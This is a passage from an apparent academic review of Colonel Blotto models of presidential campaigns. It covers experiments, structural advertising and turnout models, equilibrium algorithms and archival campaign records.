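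According to Montero and colleagues, players responded to the difference in budgets as the theory predicts. They were less successful at being unpredictable. Arad and Rubinstein describe the version in which both players had 24 units for eight battlefields. In equilibrium, every amount from 0 to 6 is about equally likely, so 2, 3 or 4 units should appear only 43% of the time. But the vast majority of amounts were in that range, and a quarter of the players began by putting 3 units everywhere. An opponent who expected this could put 4 units on six battlefields, leave two empty and win three rounds out of four.

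In *Allocation of resources in asymmetric competitions* (2014), Avrahami, Kareev and colleagues made some battlefields more likely to count than others. According to Montero and colleagues, the average number of wins reflected the players' relative strength, and players tended to put more resources on the more valuable battlefields.

Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta's experiment is the most direct comparison of the two winning rules. Their battlefields were equally valuable, and one player had more resources than the other. Montero and colleagues report that both players won about as often as predicted, and that the differences between the rules went in the predicted direction, with the weaker player leaving more battlefields empty under the highest-spender rule and spreading resources more evenly under the lottery rule. Chowdhury and colleagues remarked that inexperienced players took only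 an hour to behave consistently with equilibrium.

People can win as often as the theory predicts without playing equilibrium strategies, so comparing only results with the theory can overstate how well it describes their decisions. Casella, Laslier and Macé (2017) studied committees whose members each have a fixed budget of votes to spend over several issues. A minority can win some issues if its members concentrate their votes unpredictably. In the laboratory, the minority won as often as predicted, although its members' choices differed from the equilibrium ones. Casella and colleagues conclude that the exact choices matter less than understanding the need to concentrate votes without being predictable.

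### Patterns from round to round

Players in Duffy and Matros's experiment varied their bids, although they had no reason to under the lottery rule. The estimates imply that a typical bid differed from its equilibrium value by roughly 12 to 14 tokens with the sum objective and 16 to 19 with the majority objective, where it is harder to work out how often each battlefield matters.

Players who randomised as the highest-spender rule requires, with the same battlefield values and the sum objective, would typically be about 19 tokens from the average. The scatter under the lottery rule was around two thirds as large. A wide spread of allocations in campaign records is therefore weaker evidence for the highest-spender rule than the theory alone suggests.

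Some of this scatter came from lasting differences between people. Players who were far from equilibrium under one objective tended to be far from it under the other (correlation about 0.5). Even so, an opponent facing exactly their average bids could do no better than play the equilibrium allocation.

When the higher spender on a battlefield always wins it, an opponent can profit from any regular pattern. Chowdhury and his co-authors found that players who met a new opponent each round tended to repeat their earlier allocations, particularly on battlefields they had just won. This persistence was much weaker among players who kept the same opponent, which makes sense because a new opponent hasn't seen the previous allocation and can't exploit it. Montero and colleagues, whose players always kept the same opponent, found almost no persistence.

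Even when players avoided repetition, their choices showed other patterns. With three equal battlefields, Montero and colleagues' players assigned either almost none or about half of their tokens to a battlefield far too often, when every amount from 0 to 80 should have been about equally common. In every game they studied, the researchers found allocations that would have beaten these players more than half the time.

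Some players were also better than others. After 45 rounds, the two members of a pair were 6.8 wins apart on average, compared with the 5.4 expected under equilibrium play, and one player beat their opponent 34 to 11. In every game, players who changed their allocation more from one round to the next won more often. Allocating more to the large battlefield didn't reliably help, even though players were allocating less to it than in equilibrium.

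The order in which battlefields appeared on the screen also had a small effect. When Duffy and Matros listed them from least to most valuable, players sometimes held tokens back for the later ones, but this shifted bids by less than 5 tokens out of 120. If candidates did the same in campaigns, it would be hard to distinguish from a real preference for the states they consider last.

### Would campaign managers play differently?

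Most of these players were students, who had little money at stake and no experience of running a campaign. The newspaper readers in Arad and Rubinstein's experiment reasoned slightly further than the students. 47% of them chose four or five strong battlefields, compared with 34% of the students, but they had just played two other games that might have encouraged this. The two groups' round numbers, favoured positions and winning entries were much the same.

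*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) presented the game as a presidential election. Two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine equally valuable states, and whoever wins more states wins the election. Volunteers entered one allocation in each of three tournaments, with signed popular science books as the main prizes. Of the 215 people with a valid entry, 47% were students and 44% were working.

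In the first tournament, 55% of entries put more than 11 trips in exactly five of the nine states, the smallest possible majority. These entries won about 34 more of their 204 contests than nearly even splits did, after controlling for the players' backgrounds. The winning entry assigned 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13 trips to the nine states. It concentrated on five states but kept a few trips in the other four, so it could still win if a rival took one of the five and neglected one of the rest.

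Being employed, being a student and having a higher degree made no clear difference to the results. People with a scientific or technical background did somewhat better in the first tournament, but not in the other two. The survey recorded only broad types of occupation, so it can't show how campaign staff would have played.

The third tournament added 207 entries from 26 language models available in late 2025. People took all the top ten places and won an average of 4.63 states per contest, compared with 4.37 for the models. But the best models beat the average person. The total number of contests implies that people won about 238 of their 413 on average, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 about 291 and GPT-5 277. People hardly changed their allocations when the models joined, which suggests that they were thinking much more about the rules than about who their opponents were.

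Professionals also have more time to think, but this may not help much. Arad and Rubinstein's estimates imply that someone who took twice as long to choose an entry won only about 0.1 more battlefields out of six. The players who thought longest may have been more able or more interested, so the extra time itself could have helped even less.

Practice had mixed effects. Over 45 rounds, players in Montero and colleagues' experiment learned to spread their tokens more widely, and the share of allocations that covered every battlefield rose almost to its equilibrium level. Their spending on the large battlefield didn't improve. In the game with five battlefields, they put 49% of their tokens there over the whole experiment but 47% in the last 15 rounds, further from the equilibrium share of 58%. Players in Duffy and Matros's experiment also moved only slowly towards equilibrium. A presidential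 campaign has skilled analysts, but it gets far less practice than these students did, because it finds out only once, on election day, whether its overall allocation worked.

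## Presidential television advertising as an estimated game (2016–2025)

A presidential campaign makes thousands of smaller decisions that researchers can count, even though it has only one final result. In 2000, television stations in the 75 largest media markets (areas whose viewers receive the same local channels) broadcast 247,643 presidential advertisements. *Advertising Competition in Presidential Elections* (Gordon and Hartmann, 2016) uses records like these to estimate a structural model, which describes voters' and candidates' choices numerically so that researchers can change the election rules and simulate the result.

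### Buying advertising until it stops paying

Each voter in the model chooses the Democrat, the Republican or staying at home. A candidate's appeal in a market is

u = k + α·log(1 + A) + η.

Here A is the candidate's advertising, measured by how often the average person there sees it, and α is its persuasive power. The logarithm makes each extra exposure less effective than the one before. The term k covers local party loyalties, the economy and other known influences, while η is a local shock, such as a gaffe or news story, that candidates can't foresee when they buy airtime. Under a logit formula, the candidate wins the votes of a share eᵘ/(1 + eᵘ + eʷ) of the voting-age population, where u is the candidate's appeal, w is the rival's, and the 1 represents staying at home.

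Candidates want to win the presidency. As in Strömberg's model, extra persuasion helps only if the state is both decisive and nearly tied. A candidate keeps buying until

F × (increase in the chance of winning from one more exposure) = local price of that exposure,

where F is the value of victory in dollars. If even the first exposure isn't worth its price, the candidate buys none. Safe states can therefore go without advertising although neither side is randomising.

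Gordon and Hartmann's model does not fix the candidates' budgets. It assumes that donors give until another dollar would be worth more to them elsewhere, a point set by a parameter F, which they call financial strength. They estimate F at $128.6 million for George W. Bush in 2000, so another million dollars of advertising was worth buying if it raised his chance of winning by at least 0.78 percentage points. For Al Gore, with an F of $86.1 million, the threshold was 1.16 points. In 2004 the estimates were $289.9 million for Bush and $264 million for John Kerry, which put both thresholds below 0.4 points.

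Because the candidates have no fixed budget in this model, a change in the election rules can alter their total spending, whereas with a fixed budget it could only move money between states. The states are still linked, because winning Ohio helps a candidate only if it decides the presidency. The value of an advertisement in Cleveland therefore depends on the race in Florida. The states would be separate contests if the candidates valued electoral votes for their own sake.

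### What advertising in lopsided states reveals

The data cover the 75 largest markets, home to 78% of the population, in the 2000 and 2004 elections. They include advertising by candidates, parties and interest groups. Republicans bought no advertising in 20 of these markets in 2000 and 32 in 2004, while Democrats bought none in 28 and 25, respectively.

Campaigns advertise most where they expect a close result, so simply comparing places with and without advertising would be misleading. Gordon and Hartmann (2013), in *Advertising Effects in Presidential Elections*, compared the same markets across the two elections. They relied on changes in airtime prices, measured the year before each election, when no presidential campaign could have driven them up. A 1% increase in a candidate's advertising raised their vote by about 0.03%. That is more than the 0.014% that Shapiro and colleagues later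 found for sales of packaged goods, but less than the median of 0.05% in an earlier review of consumer goods. Even so, if nobody had advertised in 2000 and nothing else had changed, three states would have switched sides and Gore would have become president.

The logit formula is closely related to the winning rules xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ), with α in place of r. The 2016 paper estimates α at 0.07. A candidate with twice the rival's exposures in an otherwise even, heavily advertised market would therefore get only about 51.2% of the two-party vote.

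How much advertising helps a candidate win a state depends on the size of the local shocks, which Gordon and Hartmann infer from the candidates' behaviour. Candidates who could predict every result would never advertise in a state that one of them was going to carry easily, so the more they advertised in states that looked safe, the more uncertain they must have been. The estimation uses the Cook Political Report's rating of each state as a guide to what the candidates expected.

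On this reasoning, candidates were twice as uncertain in 2004 as in 2000. For a state with four equal markets, the estimates imply that the vote share would typically differ from expectations by about 2.7 percentage points in 2000 and 5.4 in 2004. If two states were equally likely to decide the election, an advertisement in one expected to split 55–45 would be 17% as likely to matter in 2000, and 65% as likely in 2004, as an advertisement in one expected to split evenly.

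Under these estimates, winner-take-all also magnifies a small advantage. A candidate with 51.2% of the expected vote has a 67% chance of carrying the four-market state under the 2000 estimate and a 59% chance under the 2004 estimate. The lottery rule gives the same 67% chance to a side that outspends its rival by two to one.

Strategists are unlikely to have become twice as uncertain between 2000 and 2004. Strömberg used votes and polls to estimate a standard deviation of 3.1 points for state swings since 1988, which is close to the 2000 figure but well below the 2004 one. Gordon and Hartmann's method treats almost any advertising in a lopsided state as a sign of uncertainty, even if it was meant to please local supporters. Gordon and Hartmann also assume that candidates' expectations were centred on the actual result, so a badly mistaken forecast would look like uncertainty.

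### How well the model fits

Gordon and Hartmann don't report a correlation between predicted and actual advertising. They treat every mismatch as an error in the recorded price of airtime. If a campaign bought more in a market than its chances there justified, they assume it paid less than the recorded price. They suggest that the large mismatches for Bush in all of California's markets in 2000 may reflect a wrong forecast of his chances there. They also exclude from this step any market where a candidate didn't advertise, which removes about a third of the 300 choices the two parties made in the two elections.

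The estimates therefore describe what candidates must have wanted and believed if they were playing equilibrium strategies, but provide little evidence that they were. A harder test would be to estimate the model on one election and use it to predict the next. Judging by the published estimates, the model would probably have predicted poorly. With the uncertainty estimated for 2000, it would have predicted far too little advertising in lopsided states in 2004, and it could not have predicted that the Democratic candidate's financial strength would triple.

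### Advertising under a popular vote

Gordon and Hartmann then simulated both elections with the national popular vote deciding the winner. The table adds the two candidates' exposures together.

| | 2000, actual | 2000, popular vote | 2004, actual | 2004, popular vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending ($ million) | 117.1 | 132.3 | 185.5 | 85.4 |
| Exposures per voter, battleground markets | 224 | 118 | 363 | 79 |
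| Exposures per voter, other markets | 48 | 99 | 67 | 60 |
| Standard deviation across markets | 110 | 37 | 231 | 26 |

Under a popular vote, advertising becomes much more even across markets, with the standard deviation falling by 66% in 2000 and 89% in 2004. Total spending rises by 13% in 2000 but falls by 54% in 2004. An extra vote now matters only if the whole country is nearly tied. The margin was about 0.5 percentage points in 2000, so votes in formerly neglected markets become worth pursuing. In 2004 it was 2.5 points, so the battleground states lose their special value and other places gain little.

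Gordon and Hartmann conclude that a popular vote would usually reduce spending, because only the 2000 election had been closer than 2004 since 1976. Later elections make this less certain, since 2016 and 2024 were also closer than 2004, with margins of about 2.1 and 1.5 points. Their earlier working paper with the same title reported that both spending and turnout would rise under a popular vote.

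The percentages also compare simulated spending with actual spending, so they include any error in how the model represents the Electoral College. A second problem is that the local shocks are independent and largely cancel out across the country, so only very close national races look uncertain. If the model included national swings, as Strömberg's does, the results for 2000 and 2004 would probably be more alike.

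These simulations hold each candidate's financial strength fixed, although donors might well give more if every vote in the country counted equally. Gordon and Hartmann acknowledge this, and that candidates would also change their policies and other parts of their campaigns.

### Cheap and expensive markets

Strömberg's model of candidate visits does not include prices, but the cost of reaching a thousand viewers varies considerably between media markets. Under the Electoral College, these price differences matter less to where candidates advertise than whether a state is close, but under a popular vote they become one of the main influences.

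Suppose reaching a person costs twice as much in one market as in another. With logarithmic persuasion, a candidate would buy roughly half as many exposures per person in the expensive market. Spending per person would differ much less, so the candidate would seem to treat the two markets more equally in dollars than in exposures.

Expensive markets tend to lean Democratic. In the simulated 2000 election under a popular vote, left-leaning markets receive 24% fewer exposures, which Gordon and Hartmann attribute to higher airtime prices. When prices are equal everywhere and both candidates have the same financial strength, the standard deviation of exposures across markets falls from 37 to 10. Local political preferences account for the remaining variation.

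Electoral College campaigns also pay more to reach battleground voters when media markets cross state lines. The Cincinnati market includes parts of Ohio, Kentucky and Indiana, so a campaign that wants votes in Ohio also pays to reach people in Kentucky. If 70% of a market's viewers live in a battleground state, reaching each of them effectively costs 43% more than the listed price. Gordon and Hartmann account for this by calculating how a market's votes could affect the result in every state it covers. In a Blotto model with states as battlefields, buying ads in Cincinnati would look like a deliberate allocation to Kentucky.

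### Inferring effort without observing it

Gordon and Hartmann used advertising choices to estimate their model, which leaves them little to test it on. *Motivated or Mobilized?* (Miller, 2025) models the four presidential elections from 2008 to 2020. It leaves the division of advertising among states out of the estimation, then compares the actual division with the model's predictions.

Miller's voters each lean towards one party and never switch, so campaigning affects only whether they vote. A person votes if

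p·b > c,

where b is the strength of the person's preference, c is the cost of voting, such as queueing, and p is the feeling that one's vote counts, which is stronger in close states. Campaign effort raises b among a candidate's own supporters and lowers it, a quarter as strongly, among the opponent's. These effects grow with the square root of effort per person.

Both candidates have fixed budgets and maximise their chance of winning 270 electoral votes, so this is a Blotto game with the majority objective. Miller estimates it as follows:

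1. Choose trial values for the influences on voters, such as the effects of education on party preference and of campaigning on turnout.
2. Calculate the equilibrium, in which each candidate's division of effort among the battleground states is the best reply to the other's.
3. Use those efforts to work out how likely the actual votes in each county would be.
4. Adjust the trial values and repeat until the actual votes are as likely as possible.

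The choice of the square root strongly affects the allocation. If effort is twice as valuable in one of two equally large states, that state gets about four times as much effort as the other, whereas with logarithmic persuasion it would get twice as much. Miller tried four powers and chose the square root because it fitted the votes best. It also had the most slowly diminishing returns of the four, so a higher power, which would concentrate effort even more, might have fitted better.

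The model still uses television records in two ways. Miller defines the battlegrounds as the ten states with the most television advertising in each election, and assumes that candidates make no effort elsewhere. These states received 87% of television spending on average, rising from 83% in 2008 to 92% in 2020 according to Miller's online appendix. Miller also calculates total budgets by scaling up television spending in these states to include other kinds of campaigning. Because the ten states are chosen from the television data, the comparison tests only how well the model predicts the way candidates divided their effort among them.

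| Campaign activity | Correlation, Democrats | Correlation, Republicans | Typical error, Democrats | Typical error, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertising | 0.80 | 0.76 | 4.4 points | 4.8 points |
| Candidate visits | 0.60 | 0.54 | 7.0 points | 6.5 points |
| Digital advertising (2020 only) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 5.3 points | 6.7 points |

The errors are in percentage points of a candidate's total. An average battleground state gets 10% of the effort, so a typical error of 4 to 7 points is large. The correlations are highest for digital advertising, but they come from ten states in one election, and the errors are larger than for television. The model evidently ranked the states better than it predicted the amounts. Miller expected a weaker fit for visits because a candidate can't divide them into small amounts.

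Strömberg's correlation of 0.9 for visits is not directly comparable because it includes safe states, which are easier to predict than differences among ten contested states. However, Florida usually comes near the top of Miller's predictions and Iowa near the bottom, which a rule based only on electoral votes would also get right. Miller doesn't report how well that rule performs. Comparing Miller's predictions with advertising records still provides better evidence of strategic behaviour than Gordon and Hartmann's estimates, because the records could have contradicted the predicted split.

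### Closeness, campaigning and turnout

Turnout in the four elections averaged 62.6% in battleground states and 56.5% elsewhere, a gap of 6.1 percentage points. Miller attributes about a third of the gap to the closeness of the race and two thirds to campaign effort. In the simulation, removing all campaigning lowers battleground turnout to 58.0%, a loss of 2.9 million votes per election. Turnout falls further, to 56.1%, when battleground voters' sense that their vote counts is also reduced to the level in other states.

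The candidates' campaigning partly cancels out in its effect on who wins, but neither side can safely stop. Miller estimates that if the Democrats alone had given up campaigning, they would have won only one of the four elections instead of three. Miller also simulates capping both budgets at the 2008 public grant of $84.1 million, adjusted for inflation. The winners stay the same, but turnout falls by an average of about 1.1 million votes. Fixed budgets are reasonable for this question because the law would set them. They would be less suitable for simulating a popular vote, because one of the main aims would be to find out how total spending changes.

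Miller checked the effect of closeness on turnout by comparing neighbouring counties that share a media market but lie in different states. Their residents see the same television advertising, but the state races differ in closeness. Going from the average closeness of a non-battleground state to an exact tie raised turnout by 1.67 points, very near the model's 1.74. When Miller measured closeness by polls instead of the final result, the increase was only about 0.9 points. In earlier preliminary estimates using state data from 1996, 2000 and 2004, Shachar found that closeness made no difference to turnout after accounting for advertising and direct contact with voters.

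The evidence that campaign effort raises turnout is also mixed. Enos and Fowler (2015) used geographic breaks in campaigning to measure the effect of whole campaigns, and concluded that campaigns bring out millions of people who would otherwise not vote. But Miller also compared neighbouring counties in the same state but different media markets, using a method developed by Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti. In that comparison, total campaign spending, as measured from advertising data, had no detectable effect on turnout, while a party that outspent its rival gained a larger share of the vote.

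This looks more like persuasion, which Gordon and Hartmann's logit formula allows but Miller's model rules out by fixing party loyalties. Campaigns might mobilise voters mostly through canvassing and phone calls, which would explain why whole campaigns have a large effect on turnout while advertising has no apparent effect. If so, television advertising would be a poor measure of the effort that Miller's model is meant to predict.

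## Computed equilibria compared with real campaigns (2013–2026)

In Gordon and Hartmann's model and in Miller's, advertising and effort bring smoothly diminishing returns, so each candidate has one best allocation. If an effort slightly larger than the opponent's is enough to win a state, candidates have to randomise, and a researcher must work out how often they use each possible allocation, when there are usually far too many to list.

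A campaign with N visits to divide among K states has

(N + K − 1)! / (N! × (K − 1)!)

ways to do it. Ten visits to three states give only 66 plans. In 2008, the Republicans made 114 visits to nine contested states, which they could have divided in about 960 billion ways. The Democrats' 98 visits allowed about 300 billion. A table pairing every Republican plan with every Democratic one would need roughly 3 × 10²³ entries.

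The formulas for the classic game and General Lotto avoid this table, but they don't cover states that lean towards one party or winning rules designed for elections. Researchers began to cover these cases in 2013.

### What a party knows about its rival's plan

Washburn, who worked at the Naval Postgraduate School, came to elections from military operations research, and *OR Forum—Blotto Politics* (2013) cites Eckler and Burr's monograph on missile allocation. In the paper's model, the party that spends more in a state, after allowing for any head start, wins all its electoral votes, and the party with a majority of electoral votes wins the election. Both parties know each other's total budget.

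Washburn considers cases where one party knows the other's plan, where both see spending as it happens, and where neither sees the other's spending. Only the last is close to a Blotto game.

Knowing a rival's spending plan is a large advantage. If one party spends its budget in proportion to electoral votes and there are no head starts, a rival who knows this can outbid it in states with exactly 270 of the 538 votes. That costs just over 50.2% of the first party's budget, so a party that publishes a proportional plan needs almost twice its rival's money to be safe.

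### Replacing billions of plans with a thousand probabilities

In 2016, Ahmadinejad and colleagues found the first method whose computing time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the game. They describe a mixed strategy by the probability of assigning each possible amount to each state, without recording which amounts occur together. For 114 visits and nine states, this takes 9 × 115 = 1,035 numbers. Under the sum objective, these are enough to calculate the expected result against any rival strategy, because each state adds to the total separately.

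The numbers must also correspond to a plan that a campaign could carry out. A campaign with two visits to divide between two states might always make one visit to the first and toss a coin between none and two in the second. That uses two visits on average, but every actual schedule would contain either one or three. General Lotto allows this strategy, but the classic Blotto game doesn't.

Ahmadinejad and colleagues' method excludes these impossible strategies, but its computing time grows with N¹²K⁴, so doubling the number of visits could multiply that time by 4,096. *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game* (Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2016) makes the problem much smaller by adding variables that track the running total of visits. One variable, for example, is the probability that a campaign has used 40 visits in the first three states and makes six in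 the fourth. The probability of reaching each running total must equal the probability of leaving it, which guarantees that every schedule fits the budget.

The number of constraints then grows with N²K, so doubling the visits only quadruples it. Behnezhad and colleagues prove that no linear program for this problem can have substantially fewer constraints. They also allow several kinds of resource, but with 100 units of each and ten states, the number of constraints rises from the order of 100,000 for one resource to the order of a billion for two. A model that combined visits with advertising money would therefore be much harder to solve than two separate models.

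In their tests, payoffs in whole-number games with equally valuable battlefields were very close to those in Roberson's solution for divisible resources. This confirms that one theoretical model approximates the other, but it is not evidence about how campaigns behave.

The shortcut also depends on the sum objective. A candidate with a one in three chance in each of three equal states might always win exactly one and never get a majority, while another with the same probabilities might win all three a third of the time. Separate probabilities for each state don't capture this difference, which matters to presidential candidates.

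### A polygon of battleground states

Thomas's *N-Dimensional Blotto Game with Asymmetric Battlefield Values*, published in final form in 2018, extends the polygon method that Laslier and Picard used for identical voters to states of unequal value, assuming equal budgets. Each side of the polygon represents a state and has a length proportional to that state's value, and all the sides must touch a circle inside the polygon.

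Finding a suitable polygon requires ordering the states so that no side is longer than its two neighbours combined. With today's electoral votes, California (54) would fit between Texas (40) and Florida (30), but not between two small states.

As before, each state is equally likely to get anything from zero to twice its proportional share. The seven main battleground states of 2024 had 93 electoral votes, including 19 in Pennsylvania and 6 in Nevada. A campaign dividing 100 visits among them should average about 20 in Pennsylvania and 6 in Nevada, but in a single election Pennsylvania could get anything from 0 to about 41. If the amounts in the two states were roughly independent, Nevada would get more visits than Pennsylvania in about one election in six.

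Thomas used presidential elections as a numerical illustration and found that individual allocations depended more on a state's size than earlier work had suggested. The illustration shows what campaigns would do if they randomised, but doesn't test whether real campaigns do so.

### States that lean one way

Morales and Thraves model existing party support directly. Among people who vote for one of the two candidates, the first candidate's expected share in a state is

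(x + α) / (x + α + y + β),

where x and y are the candidates' efforts, and α and β are their existing support. The actual vote varies randomly around this share. Candidates have equal budgets and maximise their chance of an Electoral College majority.

The algorithm for solving the game starts with a few simple plans for each candidate. It finds the equilibrium among those plans, works out each candidate's best reply to it, adds plans close to those replies, and repeats until there are no new plans to add. In the resulting equilibrium, candidates can randomise over a handful of plans out of an enormous number of possible ones.

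One invented example has ten states with 146 electoral votes in total, and the three largest have 34, 27 and 21. In the computed equilibrium, one candidate usually puts 75% of the effort into the largest state, 8% into the second and 17% into the third. The other concentrates on two of the three, leaving out the third-largest with probability 36%, the second-largest with probability 28% and the largest with probability 36%. The first candidate wins about 55% of the time. When this candidate follows the usual plan, the chance of winning stays between 54.8% and 55.4% whichever of these plans the rival chooses, so the campaigns could learn almost nothing from an election result about whether they had chosen well.

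Candidates randomise more when voters are more predictable. When results are very uncertain, each candidate has a single best plan. In the most predictable version that Morales and Thraves tried, each candidate randomises among about 13 plans on average. Their formulas imply that the vote share in the largest state, if evenly contested, has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in the main example and 3 in the most predictable version. The 3-point figure is close to Strömberg's estimate of 3.1 points for real state swings.

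Yet Strömberg's candidates don't randomise, probably largely because a candidate who abandoned a state would give up the first few visits there, which are the most valuable. In Morales and Thraves's model, by contrast, a candidate who makes no effort in a state still has existing supporters there, so the loss is limited and the effort may do more good elsewhere. Whether campaigns have reason to be unpredictable therefore depends on how much the first few visits achieve, which is hard to measure.

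Morales and Thraves also vary the strength of existing support relative to campaigning. When existing support is a tenth of its original strength, both candidates spread their effort over eight of the ten states. When it is fifty times as strong as originally, both put everything into a state with only 13 electoral votes, where the parties' existing support is nearly equal. The largest state then gets nothing because neither candidate can realistically change its result.

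Under a national popular vote in the same example, if party loyalties were strong, each candidate would instead put everything into a large region that favours the other, where there are more voters to win over. The candidates would therefore campaign in different places, whereas in Strömberg's model they choose the same allocation under either system.

Morales and Thraves note that California and Texas each had one campaign event in 2016, while Florida had 71. This agrees with their model, but also with any rule that favours large, close states. In the published version, they calibrated the model to data from the 2020 election. This makes the model's advice more realistic, but calibration alone can't show that campaigns follow that advice.

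### Learning an equilibrium through repeated play

Valles and Beaglehole went further and compared computed strategies with the visits that campaigns made. They used an algorithm that Beaglehole and colleagues had described in 2023. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Give every possible allocation the same weight.
2. Let each side draw an allocation at random, with heavier ones more likely.
3. Calculate how well each allocation would have done against the rival's draw.
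4. Increase the weights of allocations that would have done well relative to the others.
5. Repeat many times. Each side's average play gradually approaches an equilibrium.

The algorithm doesn't have to list all the allocations. It multiplies an allocation's weight by the product of the factors for its states, so it can store a small table for each state and build an allocation one state at a time. For example, if each electoral vote won doubled an allocation's weight, winning states worth 3 and 2 votes would multiply its weight by 2³ × 2² = 32. In practice, the factors are much closer to 1.

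The procedure works with any winning rule under which the results for separate states add up, and Valles and Beaglehole compared three. They considered the winner-take-all payoff of the classic game too limited for many applications, and proposed a version called Electoral Colonel Blotto as a more realistic model of campaigning.

The choice of rule can greatly change the value of a visit. A candidate who makes 12 visits to a state against the rival's 10 is certain to win it under the highest-spender rule, but has only a 55% chance under the lottery rule. If the lottery rule applies separately to each of 400 undecided voters, as in Brams and Davis's model, the chance is about 97%.

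### Proportional allocation or the 3/2's rule?

Valles and Beaglehole found that the computed equilibrium strategy was often closer to proportional allocation than to the 3/2's rule. In one comparison, its distance was 0.501 from proportional allocation and 0.828 from the 3/2's rule. This is plausible because the 3/2's rule is stable only against small changes, while the algorithm also considers plans that abandon whole states.

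The comparison covers only the average allocation, and individual draws can vary greatly around it. The distances also don't measure how many electoral votes a candidate would lose by using either rule.

A second comparison appears to contain an error. Valles and Beaglehole present the 3/2's rule as the better match, but the distances they print are 3.350 for that rule and 0.963 for proportional allocation, which would make proportional allocation the better match. The game has 20 soldiers and five battlefields, so both rules are easy to calculate.

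| Value of battlefield | Soldiers, proportional allocation | Soldiers, 3/2's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 11.4 |

If the figures are ordinary straight-line distances between these allocations and the average computed allocation, they nearly determine how many soldiers the most valuable battlefield gets. As printed, they imply 8.5 to 8.7 soldiers, slightly fewer than under proportional allocation. With the labels swapped, they imply 11.7 to 12, slightly more than under the 3/2's rule. Both versions are arithmetically possible, so we can't tell from the distances alone whether the text or the labels are wrong. This example shouldn't count as evidence for either rule until someone reruns it.

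### Could the campaigns of 2008 and 2020 have done better?

Valles and Beaglehole studied campaign visits to nine contested states in 2008 (114 Republican, 98 Democratic) and eight in 2020 (61 Republican, 45 Democratic). They calculated a party's best reply to its opponent's actual schedule. In the best replies, the party abandoned some states and used the visits to secure others, much as an allocation of 6, 6, 0 beats 4, 4, 4 in the classic game.

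Such a reply would usually exist even if a party had drawn its schedule from an equilibrium strategy, because randomising protects a player only until the rival knows the result. The calculation therefore shows that the real schedules were exploitable in the model. It does not show that the campaigns made mistakes, since neither could see its rival's complete schedule before planning its own.

A fairer test would play each real schedule against the computed equilibrium strategy. If a schedule won clearly fewer electoral votes than an equilibrium strategy would, it would be a mistake under the model's assumptions, even without hindsight. But most sensible schedules might pass, as in the Arad and Rubinstein experiment, so passing would be only weak evidence that a campaign was randomising.

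Valles and Beaglehole's candidates also maximise expected electoral votes, and the presidency depends on reaching 270. These aims can conflict. A candidate might need 20 more votes from three undecided states worth 20, 10 and 10:

- One plan gives a 75% chance in the large state and 20% in each small one. It wins 19 votes on average and the presidency 76% of the time.
- Another gives a 50% chance in the large state and 60% in each small one. It wins 22 votes on average but the presidency only 68% of the time.

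If the states' results are independent, an algorithm that counts votes would recommend the second plan, but a good campaign manager would choose the first.

Restricting the game to contested states also treats the visits a party made there as its whole budget, although the party could have made more by travelling less elsewhere or campaigning more overall. In 2020, the Republicans made 61 visits to these states and the Democrats made 45. Under the lottery rule with proportional allocation, the Republicans would therefore have won 58% of the contested electoral votes on average. But the Democrats won the presidency in both 2008 and 2020 with fewer visits to these states. Visits are only one part of a campaign, especially in the pandemic year of 2020.

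### Better solutions, few new records

Researchers can now solve much larger games than they could in 2013. But a precisely computed strategy is of limited help in judging campaigns if the model has the wrong objective or the wrong value for the effect of each visit.

Most recent work develops theory or tests algorithms on invented games. Valles and Beaglehole's comparison with actual campaign visits is an exception. The applications in Paarporn and Marden's 2026 survey are mainly problems that resemble a Blotto game.

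For elections, a useful next step would be to give the algorithm only what campaigns knew at the time, such as September polls and the rival's visits so far, and have it maximise the chance of winning at least 270 electoral votes. Researchers could then test whether its recommendations predict the following weeks' visits better than a simple rule, such as dividing visits among close states in proportion to electoral votes. If they did not, solving the full game would add little to the explanation of how campaigns behave, even if its advice were excellent.

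## What campaign records show about the models' assumptions (1952–2024)

Campaigns write down which states they mean to contest, and some of these plans end up in archives, so researchers can check several of the Blotto models' assumptions directly, without relying on how well an equilibrium fits. The political scientists Daron Shaw, Scott Althaus and Costas Panagopoulos collected such records for *Battleground*, their book on every major-party presidential campaign from 1952 to 2020. They spent years looking for private memos and records of advertising purchases (Ciciora 2024, *New book reveals Electoral College strategies in modern political era*). Shaw told Grossmann (2024), in *How the campaigns battle for electoral college victory*, that they wanted a memo naming the target states so that they wouldn't have to infer the targets from the spending they were trying to explain.

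Goux (2010), in *The Battleground State*, did similar work in presidential libraries for the elections from 1960 to 2004. Every plan in that study ranks the states in three to seven tiers, rather than simply dividing them into battlegrounds and the rest.

### How closely the two sides match

Both campaigns usually go to the same places. In *What if Hillary Clinton Had Gone to Wisconsin?*, Devine (2018) reports a correlation of 0.90 between the two tickets' visits to each state in 2016. Goux reports correlations of 0.74 in 2000 and 0.90 in 2004 among the states that George W. Bush's campaign classed as battlegrounds, but only 0.29 and 0.41 in safe states.

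The two sides' plans can differ more than their spending. In 1976, Gerald Ford's strategists counted 17 battleground states, but Jimmy Carter's considered four of them safe for one party or the other. Carter's strategists counted 15, but Ford's thought six of those leaned toward one party. This is direct evidence against the assumption that both sides agree on what each battlefield is worth. Even so, the two campaigns' spending by state had a correlation of 0.91, probably largely because both spent more in big states.

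Campaigns have also narrowed their targets. Shaw told Grossmann that Republicans put 57% of their advertising money into battleground states in 1952–1972, 45% in 1976–2000 and 75% in 2004–2020. For Democrats, the figures were 31%, 54% and 63%. According to a Washington Post count based on the *Battleground* data and quoted in The Patriot Post's *Swing States Shrink in Number*, campaigns targeted an average of 26 states per election between 1952 and 1980, but only ten states and two congressional districts in 2020. Large states used to be more likely to count as battlegrounds, but Shaw found that this was no longer true by the most recent period.

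In 2024, both campaigns concentrated on the same seven states (Axios 2024). The table uses National Popular Vote's count of both tickets' events.

| State | Electoral votes | Events in 2024 | Events if proportional to electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 19 | 62 | 50 |
| Georgia | 16 | 27 | 42 |
| North Carolina | 16 | 40 | 42 |
| Michigan | 15 | 45 | 40 |
| Arizona | 11 | 20 | 29 |
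| Wisconsin | 10 | 37 | 26 |
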